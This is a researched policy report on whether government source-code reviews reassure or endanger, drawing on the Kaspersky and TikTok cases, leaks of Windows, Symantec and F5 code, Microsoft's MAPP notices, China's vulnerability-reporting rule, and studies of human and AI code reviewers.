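The 2021 report, which covers 2020, is the latest the government has published. Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, decided not to publish any more, according to a Telegraph story summarized in City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. The center was still operating at the time of the story, but it was unclear whether anyone was writing reports. The responsible department did not explain the decision.

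The center probably still exists. Its company filed accounts for 2024 and a routine statement in December 2025, according to CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a page that repackages official company records. The Oversight Board had said that the company's sole purpose was to hold the center, so the company would have little reason to continue if the center had closed. The center also still has work to do, because Huawei equipment remains in British broadband networks and operators have until the end of 2027 to remove it from 5G. But the company's filings don't cover how many products the staff now examine or what they find.

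## Why some governments rejected code review as reassurance

Kaspersky let visitors inspect its source code and still lost the American market. TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, offered continuous review of its code, but the United States passed a law to force its sale anyway. When officials had to give reasons in these cases and in a German dispute over Kaspersky, they argued that Russia or China could order the company to cause harm later, which nobody can rule out by reading today's code. They mostly did not claim to have found a backdoor.

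### Kaspersky in the United States

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's software. According to Mayer Brown's *BIS Issues First ICTS Ban Prohibiting Sales and Updates to Kaspersky Products*, news outlets were reporting that Russian hackers had used the software to steal classified material from a National Security Agency contractor's computer. Kaspersky offered its code for independent review in October, but Congress extended the ban to the whole federal government in December.

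A federal appeals court upheld that law in 2018, finding that Congress could reasonably guard against the risk of Russia exploiting the software with or without the company's help. On this reasoning, a clean code review would have made little difference, because the risk existed even if the company was innocent.

Private customers could still buy the software until 2024, when the Commerce Department banned its sale to anyone in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives the department's reasons. The determination followed a Justice Department referral in August 2021, a subpoena and several meetings with the company.

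| Risk | Kaspersky's answer or offer | The department's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Russia can give the company orders | Two changes to its US operations and staffing | Employees in Russia would keep their technical access |
| The software can collect sensitive data | Staff in Russia see only data that can't be attributed to a specific person; further technical and operational measures | The company can change its internal policies at will, and its engineers could design a way around them |
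| The company can install malicious software or withhold protection | Existing safeguards against malicious code; further technical and operational measures | The company could do harm without adding malicious code |

The objection in the bottom row is the most damaging to code review. An antivirus company learns which programs run on its customers' computers, and it is often among the first to notice new vulnerabilities in other companies' software. It could pass this information to Russian hackers. It could also delay an update, leaving some customers unprotected against a particular Russian virus. An engineer reading the antivirus program would find nothing wrong in either case, because the program would be working as designed.

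The public part of the determination describes Kaspersky's offers only in general terms and does not mention source-code review. The details are in a confidential appendix. In July 2024, Kaspersky said it had offered to process American customers' data in the United States and to let an independent third party check that data and the company's updates and code.

The department's closest public answer is its complaint that the offers did not adequately address vulnerabilities that might enter the source code during development, which happens largely outside the United States. This complaint seems weak if the third party would have checked every update before release, since the check would work the same way wherever the code was written. The department had a stronger case about withheld updates and leaked information.

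The department cited no case of Kaspersky misusing its access, and it didn't have to, because the test under its rules is whether a product poses an "undue or unacceptable" risk. Kaspersky did not dispute that Russian law obliged it to comply with requests from the FSB, and that obligation probably mattered more than anything in the code.

New sales had to stop on July 20, 2024, and updates on September 29. The ban exempted training and threat reports that are purely informational. This fits the department's reasoning, because even a misleading report can't take over a customer's computer.

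### The German warning

On March 15, 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised everyone to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. The warning was not legally binding on German agencies or companies. Taylor Wessing (2022), a law firm, put Kaspersky's market share at around 10%.

The BSI's *Virenschutzsoftware des Herstellers Kaspersky* (2022) did not allege a flaw in the product. It pointed out that any antivirus program has far-reaching permissions on a computer and needs a permanent, encrypted connection to the vendor's servers, which the customer cannot check. A Russian vendor might attack its customers through this connection, either willingly or because the state forced it to. Hackers might also take over the vendor's systems and use them without its knowledge.

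Kaspersky (2022) replied that visitors to its transparency centers could already check its code and updates. In an open letter, its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, complained that the BSI had never accepted repeated invitations to audit the code and had given the company only hours to respond to the allegations. He concluded that the decision was purely political (Kaspersky).

An audit could not have settled the matter, because the connection and the Russian government would still have been there even if the BSI had found nothing wrong with the code. Still, ignoring the invitations looks bad for an agency whose founding law requires it to work from scientific and technical findings.

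Kaspersky's German subsidiary asked the Cologne administrative court for an urgent order against the warning and lost on April 1. The statute lets the BSI warn about a "security gap". The court read this term broadly enough to cover any antivirus software, because of the permissions such software has, so no review could have shown that Kaspersky's product had no gap.

The Cologne court considered the company's transparency measures and found that they gave insufficient protection against state interference. It could not rule out that programmers in Russia had access to European data stored in Switzerland. It also thought permanent monitoring of the source code and updates was practically impossible, given the amount of data, the complexity of the code and how often antivirus software needs updating.

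The higher administrative court in Münster dismissed an appeal on April 28. It held that the warning was proportionate and not politically motivated, according to BornCity's *OLG court ruling*. It also found sufficient indications of a risk, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI*. The court did not discuss the transparency measures in its press release.

These were urgent proceedings, in which judges examine the evidence only briefly. In June the constitutional court rejected a further complaint as inadmissible because Kaspersky had not first gone through full proceedings in the lower courts (Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022)). According to heise online's *Kaspersky*, the company had not started full proceedings by early 2026, so no German court has examined the warning in depth.

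The legal scholar Dennis-Kenji Kipker believes the BSI's files show that it decided to publish the warning before compiling its reasons (B2B Cyber Security's *Research*). If so, the agency behaved badly, but its reasons could still be good.

In January 2026 Kaspersky demanded that the BSI remove the warning. A new version of the law requires the BSI to do so after six months unless there are still sufficient indications of danger. Michels, the company's European public affairs director, argued in *Kaspersky-Warnung* that no incident in nearly four years had confirmed the BSI's fears. He also sent an auditor's report on how the company develops and releases its virus databases. Michels quoted minutes of a December 2025 BSI leadership meeting at which one official argued for keeping the warning because the facts had not changed and withdrawing it would raise doubts for no reason. According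 to Michels, the department responsible for the warning had proposed removing it.

The BSI kept the warning and told heise online that its reasons had not changed. Four years without incident are some evidence in Kaspersky's favor, but they don't do much to rule out a danger that might arise only in a crisis, when the Russian state would have most reason to use the company. Kaspersky can still fairly complain that if the problem is Russian jurisdiction, passing an audit would never be enough.

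WinFuture's *Probleme mit Kaspersky-Diensten nach Drohnenangriffen in Russland* (2026) reported that Kaspersky's customer portal, VPN and password manager failed around the world in October 2026 after drone attacks in Russia. Kaspersky said the core protection on customers' devices kept working. The outage suggests that some of its services still depended on Russia, eight years after it began moving customers' data to Zurich.

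### TikTok's offer of review by Oracle

American officials worried that the Chinese government might obtain data on TikTok's roughly 170 million American users or secretly influence which videos they saw. ByteDance wrote the recommendation engine, the program that ranks videos for each user and selects most of what they see.

After long negotiations, TikTok made its last proposal in August 2022. The appeals-court ruling on the later law, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (D.C. Circuit, 2024), describes the terms. A separate American subsidiary, with key managers subject to US government approval, would run the service and limit ByteDance's access to personal data. The American software company Oracle would host the platform and inspect its source code, including the recommendation engine. If TikTok ran code that Oracle had not reviewed, the government could order a temporary shutdown.

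TikTok's plan went well beyond what Kaspersky offered at its transparency centers. Oracle would work on the code continuously, and TikTok would risk its American business if it bypassed the review. TikTok carried out parts of the plan without waiting for an agreement.

The government doubted that Oracle could review TikTok's code. An official said in a sworn statement that the code ran to two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years. The appeals court's discussion of the review includes neither figure. In its own petition, TikTok mentioned only "millions of lines of software code", as CBS News reported, even though it was arguing that the platform was too large to rebuild.

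TikTok replied that Oracle could streamline the review with standard industry methods, and that the proposal gave Oracle 180 days for the initial review. Even at a hasty 1,000 lines an hour, reading two billion lines would take about 320 engineers three years, or more than 1,900 engineers 180 days. The three-year and 180-day estimates both presumably assumed that software would do most of the checking and people would read only the most important parts. That is a sensible way to look for flaws, but it is less reassuring when the vendor might be hiding something, because the vendor knows which parts are likely to get less attention.

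Government officials also made an argument that did not depend on the size of the code. They said that even if Oracle could verify every line, China could exert influence through commercial features of the platform that a code review would not identify. They may have meant features like the one that lets TikTok's staff promote a chosen video. Its code would look harmless because promoting videos is a normal part of the business.

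ByteDance would also have kept writing the code, partly in China, and would still have received some data. The government concluded that the agreement ultimately relied on trusting ByteDance, and it was unwilling to do so. In April 2024 President Biden signed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned in the United States.

The appeals court upheld the law that December. It accepted that TikTok's proposal would reduce the government's concerns "to some extent", but deferred to the government's judgment on whether Oracle's review would be adequate. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that the review would have failed. The government had also acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, though it said the company had censored content elsewhere at China's request.

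In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, relying on the risk to users' data. It did not have to decide whether code review could protect the recommendations.

A year later ByteDance transferred control of the American platform's data and algorithm to a joint venture, in which it kept just under 20%. Oracle and two investment firms hold 15% each. The venture retrains the recommendation engine on American users' data, keeps it in Oracle's cloud and reviews the source code continuously with Oracle's help. The settlement thus includes the code review that the government had rejected in 2022, but combines it with a change of ownership.

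ByteDance reportedly still owns the underlying algorithm and licenses it to the venture, although the law required that a sale end "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". If ByteDance's engineers keep supplying improvements, Oracle will have to check code from the same source as before.

### The argument from updates and compulsion

The governments' reasoning in these cases comes down to roughly the following argument:

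1. The product changes constantly.
2. A review covers only the version that the reviewers read.
3. The vendor must obey its home state, which could order a harmful change.
4. Therefore, reading the code does not remove the risk.

Antivirus products change through updates, many of which add detection rules without altering the program, but a rule can do harm by itself. The Commerce Department noted that Kaspersky could make daily changes to the indicators that determine which suspicious files its software sends for analysis. A rule that selected files containing the words "top secret" would turn the software into a spying tool without any change to the program.

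Vendors have a better answer to the objection that a review covers only one version, because reviewers can keep reading new ones. But they can block a harmful update only if they read it before customers install it. Kaspersky lets visitors examine past updates, which might deter the company from sending a harmful one but would not prevent it. An independent company could instead read each change, build the product itself and digitally sign it. If customers' devices rejected any update without that signature, the vendor could no longer send one secretly.

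Independent control of updates delays them, and an antivirus rule that waits a week for approval is of little use against viruses released that week. The reviewer must also recognize a backdoor that someone has disguised as a mistake. The Cologne court was probably right that permanent monitoring is impractical for antivirus software, but a firewall that gets four updates a year would be much easier to monitor.

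Vendors respond to concerns about home-state orders by placing some operations abroad. Kaspersky moved data to Switzerland, and TikTok created an American subsidiary. These steps make an order harder to carry out, but they do little about engineers who still live in Russia or China and write the code. A vendor could also move its engineers and owners, but that would make it almost a different company.

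Vendors can also reply that every company is subject to its home government. American companies must obey American courts and can receive secret orders for data, so a German ministry could make the same argument about Microsoft. But Germany considers Russia hostile and the United States an ally. That is a reasonable basis for a security decision, but a vendor can't change a judgment about governments by showing its code.

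Rejecting code review as reassurance makes sense if the aim is to remove the risk entirely. Review is still useful because it can find existing flaws and make a secret change harder to hide, but it cannot establish whether the vendor could be compelled to add a flaw later. In Britain, where officials mainly blamed Huawei's poor engineering, review produced hundreds of useful findings, even though the government later removed the company from 5G. A ministry that mainly fears an order from Moscow or Beijing will learn much less from a review, unless somebody it trusts also controls which code reaches its computers.

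Opening the code may still help vendors in ways these cases don't show, because a government satisfied with a product rarely has to explain itself in court. Spain's national cryptologic center has approved Kaspersky products for the "high" level of its security scheme, according to Michels, while Germany still advises people to replace the company's antivirus software. Both countries can inspect the same code, so they probably disagree about how much weight to give the danger from Russia.

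## What leaks and thefts of source code show about the security cost

Nobody has publicly tied an attack to a government's review of source code. Thefts and leaks are the next best evidence, because they exposed similar material to outsiders and the victims usually had to explain what had happened. Some outsiders got large amounts of source code, while others learned of a vulnerability before the vendor had patched it, as a reviewer in a clean room also might.

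### Windows code online, 2004

On February 12, 2004, Microsoft learned that parts of the source code of Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 were on the internet. The company's program for showing code to governments was a year old, and a leak from one of those governments would have embarrassed the company. Microsoft (2004) said the leak had nothing to do with the program or with a breach of its network. BetaNews' *First Exploit Surfaces from Leaked Windows Code* (2004) traced the code to Mainsoft, a Microsoft partner that used the code in one of its products.

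Within four days of the leak, an anonymous programmer published a flaw in Internet Explorer 5, Microsoft's web browser, that let an attacker take over a computer with a doctored image. The programmer credited the leaked code and named the file containing the mistake, which is strong evidence that the leak led to the discovery.

Microsoft replied that it had already found the flaw itself and fixed it in the latest release of Internet Explorer 6, but people still using version 5 had to upgrade to be safe. The leak had exposed a flaw that Microsoft knew about and had not fixed for everyone, and a government reviewer reading an old version could find similar flaws.

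Ken Dunham, an analyst at the security company iDefense, expected many more such discoveries that year, according to eWeek's *First Fallout from Code Leak Hits the Web* (2004). It is hard to tell whether he was right, because people who find flaws seldom explain how they found them. Cherry noted in *Source Code Leak Raises Issues* (2004) that the leaked code was also only a small portion of Windows.

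### Symantec and the Indian claim

In January 2012 a group calling itself the Lords of Dharmaraja threatened to publish the source code of Symantec's Norton Antivirus. The group said it had found code from a dozen software companies on the servers of Indian military intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Symantec Confirms Hackers Breached Network in 2006*. If the claim were true, this would be the clearest known case of code leaking from a government that vendors had allowed to inspect it.

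Symantec first said that the code had come from a third party. It then admitted that hackers had broken into its own network in 2006, and that its investigation at the time had been inconclusive. It still did not know who the hackers were. A spokesman, Brian Modena, said Symantec had no record of sharing code with any Indian government agency (Dark Reading's *Six-Year-Old Breach Comes Back To Haunt Symantec* (2012)). This is hard to reconcile with the Tom's Hardware report that Symantec had admitted offering its code to Indian officials for inspection. The published code dated from 2006, which fits Symantec's account, but an old copy on an Indian server would have the same date, and the hackers' claim remains unproven.

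Symantec said the current versions of its other products were safe, but it told customers to stop using pcAnywhere, a program for controlling a computer remotely, until it had finished patching the program. Chris Eng of the security company Veracode could not think of another vendor that had given such advice. Symantec had presumably rewritten so little of pcAnywhere since 2006 that people could still learn much about the current version from six-year-old code.

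The hackers later published the pcAnywhere code. According to ITPro's *Symantec hackers*, Symantec said the hackers had demanded $50,000 to keep it offline, but the hackers denied this.

Before the pcAnywhere warning, Schneier wrote in *Stealing Source Code* (2012) that he thought Symantec's biggest problem would be public embarrassment. He was mostly right, since nobody appears to have publicly traced an attack to the stolen code. But whoever took it had about six years to search it for flaws before Symantec warned anyone. When Symantec later refused Russian source-code reviews, the theft had already given it good reason to know how long old code stays useful.

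### Microsoft and the SolarWinds intruders

The Russian hackers who hid a backdoor in SolarWinds' software updates also got into Microsoft, a SolarWinds customer. They viewed Microsoft's source code from late November 2020 until the company secured the affected accounts. They opened only a few files in most repositories, but they downloaded some of the code for Azure (cloud services), Intune (device management) and Exchange (email). Microsoft (2021) judged from their search terms that they were looking for secrets such as passwords, and found no working ones in the code they had accessed.

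Microsoft (2020) said that it does not rely on keeping source code secret for security, and that it plans as though attackers know the code. This is believable because the code is widely visible inside the company, and Microsoft shows parts of the Windows code to dozens of governments. But its further conclusion, that viewing source code does not raise the risk, is overstated. A product designed to withstand disclosure can still contain unnoticed mistakes that someone reading the code could find.

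Microsoft found no sign that the intruders had used its systems to attack anyone. It would have had more trouble telling whether they later found a flaw in the Exchange code and used it elsewhere. In 2021 hackers broke into tens of thousands of organizations through flaws in Exchange, but the two events are probably unconnected. Those hackers were Chinese, and Microsoft reportedly suspected a leak from the program that gives security companies early warning of flaws.

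### F5's code and unpatched flaws

F5, an American company, makes BIG-IP, equipment that manages and filters traffic for large networks. In August 2025 it discovered hackers in its systems, and it announced the breach on October 15. The hackers had been in the systems for at least a year and had links to China, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026). They stole some of BIG-IP's source code and information about vulnerabilities that F5 was still working on.

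The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an emergency directive the same day, warning that the code could give the hackers a "technical advantage" (quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01*, 2025). F5 released patches for the high-severity flaws described in the stolen files. A week later, F5's security chief said in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the company had seen no evidence that anyone was exploiting the flaws.

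In March 2026 CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a BIG-IP flaw that F5 had disclosed on the day it announced the breach. F5 had thought the flaw could only disrupt the equipment. It now said that an attacker could run programs on the equipment, and raised the severity score from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10. Beazley Security (2026) concluded that attackers appeared to have used the stolen data.

That is plausible, but F5 has not confirmed it, and once the October patch was out, anyone could have found the flaw by comparing the old and new binaries. The date of the first attack would help distinguish these explanations, but F5's advisory does not give it. An attack before October 15 would point strongly to the theft, while one in March 2026 could have been carried out without stolen information.

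Because the hackers took both code and flaw reports, the F5 case can't show which was more useful to them, but their methods elsewhere give a hint. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), investigators at Google, described a campaign against American technology and legal firms that might help the hackers find new vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the hackers stole source code from technology vendors and, in some cases, also searched developers' email for information about product flaws. Reading about a flaw that an engineer has already found is quicker than looking for one in millions of lines of code.

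### Early warnings to security companies

Microsoft normally releases its patches on one Tuesday a month. Attackers can study them immediately, while customers may take weeks to install them. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has therefore given security companies details of the flaws in advance, so that antivirus programs and firewalls can block attacks from the first day. About 100 companies belong to it. Most get the details 24 hours ahead, and a smaller vetted group gets them up to two weeks ahead, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). The notices sometimes include code that demonstrates a flaw by triggering it.

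There is strong evidence that information leaked from MAPP in 2012. On March 15, two days after Microsoft patched a serious Windows flaw, it learned of public code that used the flaw to crash computers. Wee (2012), in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*, wrote that the code appeared to match what Microsoft had sent its partners. SecurityWeek reported that it contained markers used by Microsoft's security team. In May, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement (Wee (2012), in *MAPP Update*). The known harm was small, because a patch was already available and the code could only crash a computer.

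The suspected leak of 2025 was much more serious. In May, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking competition in Berlin. Microsoft planned to release a patch on July 8 and notified MAPP members three times between June 24 and July 7. Microsoft (2025) dated the first attempted attacks to July 7 and attributed them to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China. The victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons.

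Dustin Childs, of the security company Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, believed that a MAPP member had leaked the details, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. The timing is suspicious, and so is the way several groups began attacking at once. But the hackers might have found the flaw themselves, or learned of it through someone who saw the research in May. Microsoft's first patches were also incomplete, and it had to issue more that month. A leaked notice could therefore explain the first attacks but not all the damage that followed.

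After an investigation, Microsoft limited what its early-warning program sends to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025) reports that these members now get a general written description instead of demonstration code. Microsoft's list of partners still includes Alibaba and several other Chinese companies.

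Microsoft's decision does not confirm that Beijing passes MAPP information to hackers. A careful company would make the same change on suspicion alone, and Microsoft has not published a finding that anyone leaked the SharePoint notices. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the Washington research institute FDD, therefore overstates the evidence when it argues that the decision appears to confirm this.

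### China's 48-hour rule

Microsoft was referring to China's September 2021 rule, which requires companies to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The rule clearly covers a company's own products. It is less clear whether it also covers a Windows flaw that a Chinese security firm learns about from Microsoft, but Microsoft evidently treats its Chinese partners as if it does.

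Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, found that the Ministry of State Security (MSS) can read the reports of security flaws. Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* says the industry ministry also shares its database with China's national computer emergency center, which could give access to partners that include known hacking organizations. China's foreign ministry told Insurance Journal (2025) that the rule aims to prevent leaks and supports reporting flaws to vendors, including foreign ones. That may be true, but a vendor can still need weeks to patch a flaw after receiving a report.

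The rule's best-documented effect is on companies' behavior. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in much software, and privately told the foundation that maintains it. A month later the industry ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud subsidiary from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because it had not also reported the flaw promptly to the ministry (Atlantic Council). The penalty probably gave other Chinese companies a reason to report flaws to the ministry promptly.

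The evidence that the rule helped Chinese hackers is weaker. In 2022 Microsoft reported that they were using more vulnerabilities that were previously unknown, and said the increase "likely reflects" the rule's first full year, according to The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities*. But the hackers may have become more skilled, or defenders better at catching them.

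The MSS was probably screening vulnerabilities for its own use before 2021. In 2017 Recorded Future studied 300 vulnerabilities that China's national database had been unusually slow to publish or that Chinese hackers had used. It concluded that the MSS, which runs the database through CNITSEC, had probably delayed publication of some of the most serious ones. Chinese hackers exploited one Office flaw during a 57-day delay. The American database had already published that flaw, so the delay did more to keep Chinese users uninformed than to give the hackers a secret.

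Many of Microsoft's Chinese partners also supply this database. The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies in MAPP in 2025 and found 12 of them on the database's list of official supporters. Ten were in the top tier, whose members must submit at least 20 vulnerabilities a year, including three critical ones. One was Venustech, apparently the same "Venus" that gained access to Windows code in 2003. The quota gives top-tier members a reason to submit critical flaws that Microsoft shares with them.

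### Whether a flaw report did more harm than code

| Case | What outsiders obtained | First known use | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 2004 | Part of the code of old versions | Published flaw within four days | Strong, but Microsoft had fixed the flaw in its newest browser |
| Symantec, 2006 | Code of several products | No known attack | None |
| Microsoft, 2020 | Parts of cloud and email products | No known attack | None |
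| F5, 2025 | Part of the code and reports of unpatched flaws | Attacks discovered five months after the announcement | Possible |
| MAPP, 2012 | Details of one flaw | Demonstration code online two days after the patch | Strong, with little known harm |
| MAPP, 2025 | Details of the SharePoint flaws | Attacks 13 days after the first notice | Suspicious timing |

Advance notice of an unpatched flaw probably did more direct harm than bulk code, as one would expect. An attacker with the notice knows where the mistake is, while one with only the code still has to find a mistake, which may take months and may fail. But a thief has to use the notice quickly, because it loses much of its value once customers install the patch, while code stays valuable for years.

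But the judgment relies heavily on the SharePoint case, in which a leak has not been proven. MAPP had sent out roughly 200 monthly rounds of notices by then, and the public record contains only three suspected leaks: one in 2012, one in 2025, and one that Microsoft investigated after the Exchange attacks. Some leaks may have gone unnoticed, but most rounds evidently did not lead to attacks on that scale.

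The comparison is also biased against the notices, because their misuse is easier to trace. When an attack comes the day before a patch, investigators ask who knew about the flaw, and Microsoft has a list of the companies it told. An attack developed by reading stolen Exchange code would look like any other attack. The most successful uses of stolen code are therefore the least likely to appear in the table.

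A supervised review probably gives away less than a theft. A thief can search a copy for years with any tool, while a clean-room reviewer has a few weeks and may not be able to take notes. But a vendor that discovers a theft can respond, as F5 did when it brought in outside experts, rushed out patches and urged customers to install them. A government review prompts no such response, so a flaw the reviewers keep to themselves may stay unpatched much longer.

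### Terms for a review

These cases suggest that vendors should negotiate harder over what happens to reviewers' findings and worry somewhat less about printouts of the code. The vendor should hear of a flaw first, and the requesting state should get the technical details only after customers have had time to install a patch. The Russian certification agency's laboratories alert the developer and then report to a state database, which meets only the first of these conditions. Under Britain's exception for Huawei flaws of "national significance", the state hears before the vendor does.

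A confidentiality agreement is not enough by itself. DPTech breached the one it had signed, and the punishment Microsoft announced was expulsion. An agreement is weaker still if the law requires the reviewer to report what it finds to the state within 48 hours. A vendor that lets a Chinese laboratory read its code should assume that the Ministry of State Security will learn of anything the laboratory finds, and should weigh that risk when deciding whether the sale is worth it.

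Vendors should also keep lists of unrepaired flaws and developers' emails about them out of the review room. A ministry may reasonably want to know how well a vendor handles vulnerabilities, but records of patched flaws would show this at much less risk. If reviewers will see an old version of the code, the vendor should first repair any flaws in it that have been fixed only in newer versions.

After the visit, the vendor could do part of what F5 did after its source code was stolen, and have its own engineers look for vulnerabilities in the files the reviewers spent the most time on. That would be expensive, but it is one of the few precautions that work even if the reviewers don't disclose what they found.

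## What theory and experiments say about reading code for flaws

A mathematical model from 2002 and experiments with human and AI reviewers give some indication of how much faster someone finds flaws with the source code than without it, which leaks and thefts can't show. In the model, opening code to everyone helps attackers and defenders equally, but opening it to one government gives that government an advantage unless it reports the flaws it finds. In the experiments, human reviewers miss many flaws. AI systems now find some that people overlooked for decades, and they can also search binaries.

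### Anderson's model of open and closed code

Vendors argue that access to source code helps attackers, while supporters of open-source software reply that it helps defenders find and fix flaws first. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson showed that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel out.

His model comes from research on software reliability. Each flaw has its own chance of turning up in an hour of testing. Testers tend to find the easy ones first, and the vendor fixes them, so the remaining flaws are harder to find. After t hours of testing, the chance of finding a flaw in the next hour is roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Ten times as much testing therefore cuts that chance to about a tenth.

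The chance can't be much higher than this. It only falls over time, so today's chance multiplied by t can't exceed the number of flaws that testers have already found, which can't exceed the number in the original program. The chance is therefore at most the original number of flaws divided by t. Anderson gives a harder argument in an appendix to show that the chance stays close to K/t rather than falling far below it.

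Now suppose that flaws are λ times harder to find without the source code. If defenders test with the source code and attackers have only the binary, an attacker's chance of finding a flaw per hour drops to K/(λt). But if defenders also have only the binary, their t hours of testing are worth t/λ hours with the source code. They leave more flaws behind, and the attacker's chance returns to K/t.

The result depends on strong assumptions, which Anderson later listed in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. There must be many flaws, they must be independent of one another, testers must find them at random, and the vendor must fix each one immediately. He did not think real software meets these conditions. He wanted people to stop arguing about openness in general and look at what makes open and closed systems unequal in a particular case.

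### What changes when one government reads the code

Showing the code to a single government upsets the balance, because only that government's search for flaws speeds up.

Suppose customers and outside researchers have spent 100,000 hours looking for flaws in a firewall. Let K be 100, and let λ be 4, which is within the estimate of 3 to 5 that Anderson cites for mature systems. The example ignores the vendor's own testers, who have the source code, because Anderson expected outside testers to do far more of the work before long.

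If no outsider has the source code, the 100,000 hours are equivalent to only 25,000 hours with it. Someone who then got the code would have a 1 in 250 chance of finding a flaw each hour, compared with 1 in 1,000 for someone with only the binary. If everyone has the source code, all 100,000 hours count, and the chance is again 1 in 1,000.

| Who can read the source code | Average search for the next flaw: inspecting government | Average search for the next flaw: other attackers |
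|---|---|---|
| No outsider | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Everyone | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| One government | 250 hours | 1,000 hours |
| One government, after it reports what it found in 800 hours | 258 hours | 1,032 hours |

In this example, ten engineers who spend two 40-hour weeks in a transparency center, or 800 hours in total, would find about three flaws. They would find fewer than one if they searched the binary for the same time. If they keep the flaws secret, their government has three ways into every customer's firewall, and the other customers are no safer. If they report all three and the vendor fixes them, other attackers need about 3% more time to find a flaw.

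That benefits the other customers only slightly. A duty to report matters mainly because it stops reviewers from keeping flaws for themselves. Anderson made a related point with the extreme case of a system that has a million flaws, each taking a billion hours to find. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who searches for a million hours has about a 0.1% chance of finding that same flaw.

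A flaw can also stay secret for a long time. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. At that rate, about three quarters would still be secret after five years. The rate may be higher now, because the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026.

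The United States, like Russia and China, might keep a flaw to itself. Anderson wrote that the US government preferred to hear about flaws in some products first, so that its police and intelligence agencies could exploit them for a while.

### How many flaws human reviewers find

The model rests on the assumption that source code makes flaws easier to find. *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) provides some evidence. Nine professional teams had each spent 30 hours building a version of the same website. Finifter read the source code of all nine versions, about 21,000 lines, in roughly 26 hours. The researchers also attacked the running websites with an automated tool that did not use the source code.

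Finifter found 71 vulnerabilities by reading the code, and the tool found 39. Only 19 were the same, so together they found 91. Of the 20 that Finifter missed, eight resembled others he had caught in the same program, so he apparently knew what to look for but overlooked them. Another eight were in ready-made components that he had not reviewed.

This supports giving inspectors the source code, but it doesn't give a value for λ. The study compared a person who had the code with a tool that didn't. A better test would give equally skilled people the same time and only half of them the source code.

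The same two researchers later joined a team that hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and developers with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a willingness to report anything suspicious.

Another experiment tested whether 146 participants, most of them software developers, would notice when a program fails to check incoming data, the kind of mistake in the firewall example. Telling them to look for a security problem helped, but many still missed the flaw unless the code made a familiar kind of attack obvious.

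Researchers later compared four methods on a medical-records system and found that automated scans of the source code caught the most vulnerabilities. People who explored the running program by hand found more severe ones, and each method caught some that the others missed. A ministry that only reads code in a clean room would therefore miss flaws that it could find by testing the product in its own office.

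These programs were tiny compared with Windows or the software in a base station, and the reviewers had no reason to suspect the programmers of hiding anything. A government team might be more skilled, but it would have much more code to read.

### Whether reviewers spot a hidden backdoor

There is less experimental evidence on deliberate backdoors, although they are the main reason governments give for asking to see code. In the best-known recent case, in 2024, someone who had spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a free compression program, added a backdoor to it. Anyone could read the code, but Andres Freund, the engineer who discovered the backdoor, first noticed that logins to a test computer were taking about half a second too long.

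The attacker had disguised most of the backdoor as test data. A script that activated it was in the packages people downloaded but not in the public code repository, so someone who read only the repository could not have found the whole backdoor. Build equivalence is meant to solve this same problem.

New tools may reduce how much code reviewers have to read. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) presents Lily, which checks new releases for backdoors. The releases in one test differed by between 1,589 and 2.1 million lines of code, and Lily's reports directed the reviewer to an average of 12 lines or fewer for each program. But a ministry seeing a product for the first time may have no trusted earlier release to compare it with.

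The same problem affects the results in *AttackonCTF* (2026), where AI systems found 75% to 83% of the flaws people had planted in computer-chip designs. The systems had direct or indirect access to clean versions of the designs, so they may have just spotted the differences. A real inspector seldom has a clean copy. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that disguising code lowered AI detection of flaws in some cases and raised it in others.

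### What AI finds in source code

AI systems have been finding previously unknown flaws in real source code since at least 2024, when Google reported the first discoveries by its Big Sleep system. Lbath and colleagues write that by October 2025, AI systems could find, confirm and repair vulnerabilities in real software without human help.

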